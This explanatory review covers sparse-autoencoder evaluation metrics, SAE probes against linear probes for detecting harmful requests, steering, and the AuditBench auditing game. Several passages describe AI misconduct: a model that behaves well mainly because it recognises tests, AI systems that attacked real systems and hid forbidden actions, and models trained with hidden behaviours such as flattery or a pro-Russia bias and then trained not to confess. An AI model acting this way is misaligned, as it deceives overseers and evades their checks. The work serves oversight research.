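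The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. The average rank correlation between metrics was +0.44 across the four very different SAEs but only +0.08 across the four similar ones, where sparse probing with one latent correlated at −0.4 with sparse probing with ten. Any single correlation over four SAEs is weak evidence, but an average this close to zero suggests that the choice of metric largely determines which of several similar SAEs scores best.

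Reconstruction error was the most consistent measure. It ranked the four Matryoshka variants in the same order for every seed, which helps to explain why designers like it. But the ranking was little help in identifying the variant with the best latents, because Matryoshka training gives up some reconstruction by design, and the variant with the fewest nested groups always had the lowest error.

### Thirty-five SAEs and a perfect dictionary

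To find out whether a metric measures the right thing, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality. SynthSAEBench, the set of artificial activations with 16,384 known features, made this possible. Each activation is a sum

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (usually zero) and $b$ is a constant. The directions share 768 dimensions, so they overlap. About 34 features are active at a time, and the most common fire hundreds of times as often as the rarest. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does and siblings exclude each other. "Golden retriever", for example, would require "dog" and rule out "poodle".

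Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven values of L0. Each had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models. Chanin measured their true quality with MCC and F1. MCC pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. F1 measures whether a latent fires when its feature is present and not otherwise. Chanin also built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP and checked whether they ranked the 35 SAEs in the same order as MCC and F1. The test did not cover automated interpretability and RAVEL, which need real text and a real language model.

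Sparse probing did fairly well. For single features, its rank correlation with MCC was +0.70 using one latent and +0.76 using four. For combinations of features, it reached +0.87 using 16. It tracked F1 less closely, since a probe can set its own threshold, which makes up for a latent that fires too often. It was also too easy for good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

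TPP with ten latents had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03) and a strong negative correlation with F1 (−0.69). Its correlation with MCC was higher (+0.42) on rare features that the SAEs had no room to represent, even though a sound metric should show no correlation there.

With ten latents, SCR had a correlation of +0.65 with MCC. But Chanin also built a perfect dictionary, with 4,096 true directions and exactly the right activations, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. With 500 latents the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. One plausible cause is that SCR zeroes a fixed number of latents. If a single latent holds the whole unwanted cue, zeroing ten also deletes nine other features, and zeroing 500 deletes far more. Zeroing deletes fewer other features when an SAE spreads the cue over many latents.

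SCR's correlation with MCC also ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 when Chanin changed how often features fired or how much their strength varied. Each variation used only five trained SAEs, so the individual correlations are rough estimates.

| Metric (latents used) | Variation between seeds | Smallest reliable difference | Trend during training | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer sparse probing (5) | 0.2% | 0.008 | Rises | Not tested |
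| Original sparse probing (1) | 1.2% | 0.035 | Rises | +0.70 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.2% | 0.004 | Rises | Not tested |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | 0.016 | Rises | Not tested |
| SCR (10) | 4.4% | 0.031 | Falls for BatchTopK | +0.65 |
| SCR (500) | 6.2% | 0.086 | Falls | −0.64 |
| TPP (10) | 39% | 0.039 | Rises | −0.03 |
| TPP (500) | 2.8% | 0.039 | Falls | +0.60 |

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, but both detected a faulty decoder in another of the audit's tests. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE so that each latent had some other latent's direction, which made the SAE useless for editing a model. The shuffled SAE still scored 0.86 on sparse probing and 0.79 on automated interpretability, the same as before, because neither metric uses the decoder. Its SCR score fell from 0.21 to about zero, TPP from 0.05 to about zero, and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29.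 Researchers who drop SCR and TPP therefore still need RAVEL or a reconstruction measure to catch a faulty decoder.

### SAEs with random parts

Chanin also scored an SAE with random weights, tuned to have the same L0 as the real one. The random SAE scored 0.74 on sparse probing and 0.69 on automated interpretability, while the real SAE scored 0.86 and 0.79. Without a random baseline, a sparse probing score of 0.74 could be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result.

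Korznikov and colleagues had made such comparisons the centre of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B alongside three baselines that could learn only in part:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
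- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. But no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, as the results for BatchTopK in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B show:

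| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Scoring a random SAE is a null test, which shows what score the metric gives to something that lacks the quality in question. If an SAE with random directions scores 0.69, a trained SAE's 0.72 is weak evidence that it has learned the model's true features. Size alone can produce such scores, because sparse probing selects the latents that best match a concept. These SAEs had 73,728 latents, and some will match almost any concept by chance.

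The null test doesn't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, because a metric this insensitive could miss a large difference. It also doesn't show that the metrics misrank SAEs, since the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

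The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the match on causal editing, is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can still be much closer to a real concept than an unrelated direction would be. This probably doesn't fully explain the match, because when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned component of at most 0.31, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

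Trained and frozen SAEs all scored about 0.5 on causal editing in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B. RAVEL averages success at making the intended change with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would in principle also score about 0.5. The similar scores probably mean only that none of these SAEs could edit much.

### The TopK exception

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the true features. They created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 independent features, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

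In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK recovered about 0.1 per cent (three of 3,200).

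In the realistic version, designs with the same explained variance differed about fivefold in their recovery of known features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its limit applies to each token separately, which leaves training less room to settle on a different solution.

On real activations, frozen TopK SAEs came about as close to trained TopK SAEs as the frozen versions of other designs did to their trained versions. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simple artificial data. They may be right, but this evidence can't show it. If the metrics can't be used to determine whether an SAE has learned true features, they can't show that TopK failed to learn them on real activations.

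### High-frequency latents and misleading averages

SAEBench's interpretability score is an average over randomly chosen latents, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens counts no more than one that fires once in a million. In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed why this is a problem by imagining an SAE in which most latents each detect one particular bigram (a pair of adjacent words), while a few dense (frequently firing) latents do all the reconstruction. The average score is high because the bigram latents are easy to explain. But someone looking at the latents active on a real sentence would find mostly dense ones that made no sense.

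They recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent fires:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires and $s_i$ is its interpretability score.

Suppose SAE A has 100,000 latents that each fire on 0.1 per cent of tokens and score 0.9 for interpretability. SAE B has 50 latents that fire on every token and score zero, and 99,950 that each fire on 0.05 per cent of tokens and score 0.9. The plain average is 0.90 for both. If latents are weighted by how often they fire, the average is still 0.90 for A but only 0.45 for B, because about half of B's active latents on a typical token are uninterpretable.

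L0 doesn't show the problem either, because it equals the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, which is 100 for both SAEs. A training penalty on L0 therefore doesn't stop a few latents from firing constantly, as long as others fire less. Smith and colleagues found such high-frequency latents in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and many of them seemed uninterpretable.

They tried adding a term to JumpReLU's sparsity penalty that grows with the square of the frequency:

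$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

Latents that fire much less often than $f_0$ receive almost the same penalty as before, while those that fire more often receive a much larger one. With $f_0$ at 10 per cent, the sum is about 101 for SAE A and 600 for SAE B. In real SAEs, the new penalty removed most high-frequency latents and made reconstruction slightly worse.

The choice of average affected how the designs compared. With the plain average, Smith and colleagues saw no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs were slightly ahead and the JumpReLU versions slightly behind. With the weighted average, JumpReLU with the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU, and Gated SAEs did best at low L0.

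Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement. Some high-frequency latents may represent something real that nobody has yet interpreted, and the penalty may just split one of them into several rarer latents that are equally hard to interpret. They also had not tested the new SAEs on a downstream task.

### What remains of the case for Matryoshka

Matryoshka did best on five SAEBench metrics, including SCR and TPP. Bussmann and colleagues also relied on SCR and TPP to claim that Matryoshka separates concepts better than other designs. If researchers follow Chanin's advice and discard both metrics, Matryoshka still leads on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL.

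The SCR result may still deserve some weight. Matryoshka's lead of 30 to 40 per cent was larger than the smallest reliable difference for SCR with 20 latents, which was about 12 per cent of the score on the SAE that Chanin tested. Karvonen and colleagues also used 20 latents, and SCR scores at that setting still rose with true quality on the main set of artificial data. The TPP result is much weaker evidence, because TPP scores with 20 latents varied by 36 per cent between seeds.

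The other three wins are also limited. Matryoshka had a large lead on absorption, but it was designed to fix that specific fault. Karvonen and colleagues found that the original sparse probing test barely distinguished between SAE designs. RAVEL's overall score is repeatable, but an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder can match a fully trained SAE on it.

Matryoshka matched the true features best in SynthSAEBench, and this evidence doesn't depend on any of these metrics. It generally still scored highest on MCC and F1 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations between features or made the hierarchy deeper. But when features varied greatly in strength, the old ReLU design had the best MCC.

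Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the same artificial data and got the opposite result. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of inactive latents, and did not test plain TopK. Matryoshka's rank may therefore depend heavily on how it is trained.

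In that second comparison, explained variance ranked the four designs in the same order as true recovery: TopK at 0.90, JumpReLU at 0.84, BatchTopK at 0.80 and Matryoshka at 0.77. Both groups used the same data, but reconstruction ranked the designs correctly only in this group's experiment.

Matryoshka is still a sensible choice for someone worried about absorption. But there is now much less reason to think it beats designs with better reconstruction on practical tasks, because of the benchmarks where it clearly led, SCR was the closest to a practical task.

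### Objections to the tests

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that SynthSAEBench's artificial data may not resemble a language model's activations. Real concepts may not all be directions, and nobody knows how many there are or how strongly they correlate. The researchers defend the benchmark as a minimum standard, because an SAE design that fails when every concept is a direction, as SAEs assume, is unlikely to work on a real model.

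That argument supports negative results better than positive ones. It gives a reason to distrust a metric that ranks a perfect dictionary below flawed ones, but sparse probing could pass a test on artificial data and still misrank SAEs trained on a language model. Even the negative result for SCR may not carry over to real models. SCR's correlation with quality ranged from strongly positive to slightly negative across versions of the artificial data, and nobody knows which version most resembles a real model.

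Another objection is that a small advantage over a random baseline may still matter. Guessing gets 50 per cent in sparse probing, so scores have a limited range. With five latents, the trained BatchTopK SAE in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B was right 85 per cent of the time and the best baseline 80 per cent, which is a quarter fewer mistakes for the trained SAE. In the later layer the figures were 90 and 83 per cent, or about 40 per cent fewer mistakes, which would be a large improvement in a working detector.

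Without a trained SAE, someone who needed a detector and had labelled examples would train a linear probe directly on the activations rather than use a random SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained such probes for the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

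## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes at detecting harmful requests

Linear probes also beat SAEs on a real language model when Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared them in 2025. The task was to recognise when a user is asking for help with something harmful, which AI companies need to do.

Smith and colleagues had put a lot of work into SAEs but couldn't tell how well SAEs worked. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with hard problems, such as finding out whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, SAEs should already make something new possible. So they looked for a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability, had an objective score, mattered to other people, and plausibly favored SAEs. They would count it as a success if SAEs beat a well-made baseline or came close to it using a clearly different method.

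The researchers expected probes on sparse autoencoder latents to outperform linear probes on raw activations out of distribution. A linear probe on raw activations has a weight for every dimension, so it can fit many faint quirks of its training data. A probe that uses only a few latents is less able to do this. If each latent stood for a real concept, such a probe should rely on the few concepts that matter and keep working when the style of the prompts changed.

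### How the team built the test

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The labels depended only on the request, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if the model complied.

Smith and colleagues then made the harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. They added jailbreaks (wording meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse) to some of the harmful prompts. They also created harmless prompts that look dangerous by placing harmful-sounding text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in the text.

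The out-of-distribution set took its prompts from new sources: a second collection of harmful requests, a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal set of chat data. The jailbreaks and innocent tasks used as disguises also did not appear in the training data. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it used the weaker ones for training. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

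All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Taking each feature's highest value across the prompt generally worked best, but using only the values at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. The activations at that marker seem to summarize what the model has computed about the request.

### Near-perfect probes and weaker latents

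The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 out of distribution. Smith and colleagues had not expected such a simple tool to do so well on a property that seemed complex. They concluded that developers could already use linear probes as monitors that need little compute.

Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a sparse probe classified the training data and the ordinary test set almost perfectly, but it was clearly worse out of distribution. The team had expected a sparse probe to do better out of distribution, though it might do worse on the ordinary test set.

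The SAEs' training data may have put them at a disadvantage. DeepMind had trained them on the chat model's activations on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on real chat data. The best single latent then came close to the linear probe in some cases, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data did no better, and neither did adding the harmful-intent prompts to the fine-tuning data.

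In one variant of the fine-tuning, the team first reset some of the latents to random values so that they could learn concepts specific to chat. The resulting SAEs could score lower on automated interpretability than the original ones, yet they detected harmful intent better. Someone choosing by the interpretability score would then have kept the SAE that was worse at this task. Smith and colleagues treat the result as uncertain. They suggest that the scores were lower because fine-tuning was short, which left the new latents less well trained than the ones they replaced, and because the average also gave credit for old latents that were easy to explain but irrelevant to harmful requests.

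### What the reconstruction left out

A sparse probe can fail because it uses too few latents, even if the SAE has kept all the information. To separate the two, Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which draws on every active latent. They measured how much AUROC these probes lost compared with probes on the raw activations:

| SAE | Training data | Ordinary test set | Out of distribution |
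|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the ordinary test set, the original SAE's loss of 0.0018 means the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one more pair in every 550. Out of distribution, it did so in about one more pair in every 20.

Reconstruction error does not reveal this because it counts all variance equally. Suppose the direction that a harmful-intent detector needs carries 0.1 per cent of the variance in the activations. An SAE that discards this direction entirely can still explain 99.9 per cent of the variance. If one SAE explains 90 per cent but drops the direction, and another explains 85 per cent at the same L0 but keeps it, the first ranks higher on the frontier even though it is useless for the detector.

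The ordinary test set probably hid the loss because its two classes differed in many ways. A probe without one cue can use others that work equally well on prompts from the same sources. When the sources and disguises change, some of those other cues stop working, and the missing cue starts to matter.

These figures show that a researcher can't assume a small reconstruction error means a small loss for the user. They don't show that better reconstruction makes a worse detector, because they compare an SAE with no SAE, and a perfect reconstruction would lose nothing. The ranking of the two SAEs on the ordinary test set may also be wrong, since the original lost less there but more out of distribution. But the team suspected that its setup was noisy, and the 0.0006 difference on the test set could easily be chance.

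### Scarce data, wrong labels and shifted inputs

Harmful intent could have been an unrepresentative task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 binary classification datasets, ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two members of the DeepMind team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on this study.

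The researchers expected SAEs to do worse than linear probes when training data was plentiful and clean, because an SAE discards information. They hoped that meaningful latents would help when a good probe is hard to learn, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured the value of SAEs as the change in test AUROC when SAE probes are added to the available methods, which already include logistic regression and four other standard classifiers. To avoid counting lucky wins, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data for each dataset, as a practitioner would, and then used it on the test data.

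With plentiful data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. With scarce data or unbalanced classes, it chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, again without a meaningful average gain. The procedure doesn't work when labels are wrong, because the validation labels are wrong too, so the study compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probe did no better. Results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B in all of these conditions.

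Kantamneni and colleagues used eight datasets to test the probes on changed inputs, such as translated text or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally held up better than the SAE probes, and one latent illustrates why. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French translations was 0.64. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", gave no reason to expect this difference between languages.

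They also checked whether the SAE probes relied on irrelevant latents. A language model ranked eight latents per task by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUROC on the changed inputs for two of the three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost when the inputs changed. Most of the loss came from latents that were relevant but too narrow.

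By contrast, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported, in 2024, that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations at detecting misuse of biology. They trained the SAE probes on each latent's highest value across a prompt's tokens, and the baseline probes on the highest value of each raw activation dimension. Taking the maximum makes sense for a latent that represents a concept, but a single raw dimension usually doesn't represent anything in particular, so the baseline was weak.

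Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced both the SAE probes' advantage and its cause. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Pooling latents over all tokens raised this to 19.6 per cent when the baselines still used one token. Adding a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token lowered the figure to 8.7 per cent.

### Newer designs, wider dictionaries and higher L0

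Unlike the results above, the study's comparison of eight SAE designs helps test whether reconstruction ranks SAEs correctly. The designs were published between October 2023 and December 2024, while reconstruction at a given sparsity was improving. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs trained for SAEBench on Gemma-2-2B and built probes from 16 latents each. They scored each design at the L0 setting with the highest average AUROC.

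Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was small compared with the scatter and not statistically significant. In a post about the paper, its lead authors Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels concluded that reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy" for the tasks people care about. With only eight designs and no clear conflict between the two orderings, the results don't demonstrate a misranking. They do suggest that more than a year of progress on the frontier did little to improve probing.

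Dictionary width gives another reason to doubt that better reconstruction leads to better probes. Wider SAEs generally reconstruct better, but on Gemma-2-9B, probes on SAEs with 16,000 latents performed about as well as probes on SAEs with a million, and the narrower ones were very slightly better.

L0 mattered much more. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes. They also tend to reconstruct better, so here better reconstruction went with better probes. A researcher who chose sparse SAEs because they are supposed to be more interpretable would have ended up with worse detectors. Raising L0 presumably stops helping at some point, given the peak that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on smaller models.

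### Flaws that the SAEs exposed

The harmful-intent comparison does not account for how the SAEs helped improve the linear probes' training data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed them all before the final comparison. A linear probe trained on the uncorrected data would presumably have learned these cues and done worse out of distribution.

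Researchers can use SAEs this way even when they plan to monitor a different model, because the flaw is in the data. A public SAE for a small model could help clean the training data for a probe on a much larger one.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar use in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent fired on sentences labelled grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25 per cent of the labels. Human reviewers had earlier disagreed with only 13 per cent, so the models may have been too strict. On the disputed sentences, the single latent matched the majority vote more often than a probe with 128 latents did, and that probe matched it considerably more often than logistic regression. This is probably because the faulty labels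 were used only to help select the latent, not to train it.

Simpler methods could expose the same flaws, though. Among sentences labeled grammatical, those that logistic regression most confidently called ungrammatical were also mostly mislabeled. In another dataset, an SAE latent revealed that text written by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop and human text in a space. The researchers later ran an ordinary probe for the same task over millions of tokens of unrelated text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation.

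Kantamneni and Engels still found the job considerably easier with SAEs, because public tools already provide descriptions of the latents. They also think their substitute would miss some flaws. An ordinary probe combines everything it has learned into one score, so its strongest responses reveal the dominant cue but may hide weaker ones. An SAE lists these cues separately. Neither study measured how much time using SAEs saves, which would be the natural test of an exploratory tool.

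### Whether harmful intent was a fair test

The linear probe scored above 0.999, so the task could show that SAEs were worse but left almost no room to show that they were better. A harder out-of-distribution set, on which the linear probe made more mistakes, would have been more informative. However, the SAE probes also failed to do better on the many datasets in the other study where there was room for improvement.

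Smith and colleagues became less sure afterwards that even an ideal SAE should outperform a linear probe. "Harmful intent" may be a blend of many concepts, partly set by the people who wrote the labels. A probe with access to every dimension can learn the blend, but a probe limited to a few latents cannot, however faithful those latents are to the model. Alternatively, the model may build harmful intent from a few concepts that current SAEs learn badly or miss. SAEs may also represent misleading cues as cleanly as useful ones, so that limiting a probe to a few latents does not favor the useful ones. The team suspects a mixture of these explanations.

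If SAEs learn the right concepts badly, harmful-intent detection is a good test for future designs, because a better SAE should score higher. But if the property is a blend, an SAE could become more faithful to the model without improving on this test.

A reader of the team's post argued this last point further. SAEs are appealing because they might find the concepts a model uses, but the experiment started from a human concept. If the model's concept of a harmful request differs slightly from the benchmark's, a latent that captured the model's concept perfectly would score lower because of that difference. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, for example whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read.

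Sam Marks, who helped develop the method for removing classifier bias that the SCR metric automates, made a different defence of SAEs in the same discussion. He argued that a linear probe needs examples that isolate the property it is meant to detect, and that for some properties nobody can collect such examples. It may be impossible, for instance, to build a dataset that separates a model saying what it believes from a model saying what it thinks the user believes. Someone who can read an SAE's latents could still find and remove the unwanted cue. Marks acknowledged that deleting certain words had also worked well on the professors-and-nurses task, which made the SAE method's success there less impressive. Another participant doubted that cases where the data can't be collected would arise often, because people could put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

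### Steering

SAEs also did poorly at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the same problem in Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

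### From better frontiers to proxy tasks

Smith and colleagues found the harmful-intent result disheartening, but it would not have changed their plans by itself. Other groups were reporting similar failures on probing, steering and unlearning, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did. SAEs had beaten fair baselines mostly on simple concepts in artificial settings. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

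These results led the team to cut back its SAE research. The team thought future work on SAEs should focus much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the faults that limit SAEs in practice. It gave Matryoshka training, which targets absorption, as an example of a promising direction.

By December 2025 this had become a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the same team wrote that it could have made much faster progress on SAEs with proxy tasks as a guide. It now asks researchers to start from a "North Star", a concrete goal that would help advanced AI to go well, and then to choose a task on current models that tracks it. Researchers check the task by asking whether success on it would convince them that the goal had come closer. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this check because the team can't name a goal that lower error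 clearly serves.

The policy also asks researchers to start with simple methods (prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, and linear probes) and to develop a new method only when these fail. For open-ended exploration, the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working. It then looks for evidence that can be understood without interpretability concepts. For example, a change in how often a model resorts to blackmail would count for more than a latent with a convincing description.

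Critics think this could exclude the most valuable research. One commenter on the post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is also more hopeful about understanding whole networks. But in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata does not want to return to refining reconstruction objectives. The essay argues that the neurons in modern models are mostly understandable, so researchers can study them directly without training a second network to untangle them.

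Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic used objective tasks differently. According to DeepMind's post, Lindsey found them useful as a final check on an idea but of little help during exploration, and was wary of focusing too much on them. A year later, in December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had also moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring misaligned thinking that a model leaves unstated and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

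Lindsey's stated reasons for the change have little to do with SAE benchmarks, so it should not be read as a judgment on SAEs alone. One reason is the worry that models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable. OpenAI had reported the same problem, finding GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

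Anthropic is also still working on SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant that averages over turns of a conversation, and called SAEs a valuable tool. By then, Kantamneni had become a lead author on Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, which are also trained on reconstruction error.

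## Auditing tools scored alone and in an investigator's hands

An alignment audit checks an AI model for behaviour that its developers did not intend or that the model conceals. An auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for, whereas a probe for harmful requests has one known property to detect. The downstream test of an auditing tool is therefore whether investigators find the hidden behaviour more often with it than without it.

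Researchers run this test as an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a secret behaviour, and a second team, which doesn't know the secret, tries to uncover it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in the laboratory. In a game that Marks and colleagues organised in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to do whatever reward models score highly.

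AuditBench makes the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator.

### AuditBench's models, investigator and tools

Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost every conversation, while others need a particular trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and responds normally to everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

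They planted every behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on texts about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 that has the behaviour, and the model then shows the behaviour when told it is PRISM-4. At this stage, the document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9 per cent, so an investigator could often have succeeded just by asking.

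The models therefore received further training against confessing, also in two versions. The milder version, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), has the model imitate transcripts with the confessions edited out. The stronger version, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confessing make 56 models.

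The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Each configuration gives it one additional tool. At the end of an investigation, the investigator names up to ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeds if a judge model finds the true one among them.

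Black-box tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's side of the conversation, and with text completion, it continues text without chat formatting. These three tools also have scaffolded versions, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the target's responses to the agent. Another tool provides summaries from Petri, a program that puts a target through difficult scenarios and has a judge describe what happened.

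White-box tools use the target's activations. The agent can read lists of active SAE latents, answers from an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), or the output of the logit lens, which shows the words that a middle layer's activations make most likely. It can also steer the target. Honesty steering subtracts the activations of a deceptive reply from those of an honest one and adds the difference to the target's activations as it writes.

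### Two tests without an investigator

A white-box tool needs many design decisions before an agent can use it. For example, the raw lists of SAE latents were too long and noisy, so the researchers had a language model discard latents about grammar and formatting, then drop any token whose remaining latents did not form a coherent group. They had to decide how strict this second filter should be, and they developed two static evaluations to compare such options quickly.

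The single-turn evaluation gives all of a tool's outputs to Claude Haiku 4.5 in one prompt. Haiku makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, which are scored the same way as in a full investigation.

In the strong-evidence evaluation, a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is given the hidden behaviour and judges separately whether each output reveals it or would at least lead an investigator to the right area. It must reject hints that are too generic, or too subtle for someone scanning many outputs to notice. The tool passes on a target if at least 10 per cent of its outputs count as strong evidence. This test leaves out the work of coming up with a hypothesis, which is harder than recognising evidence for a known answer.

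The researchers used the strong-evidence judge to set the strictness of the SAE filter, a similar threshold for the logit lens, and the steering strength. For honesty steering, they tried nine strengths from 0 to 2 and chose 0.75. Stronger steering produced evidence more often but made the replies less coherent, so they did not simply pick the highest-scoring strength.

### Success rates with an agent

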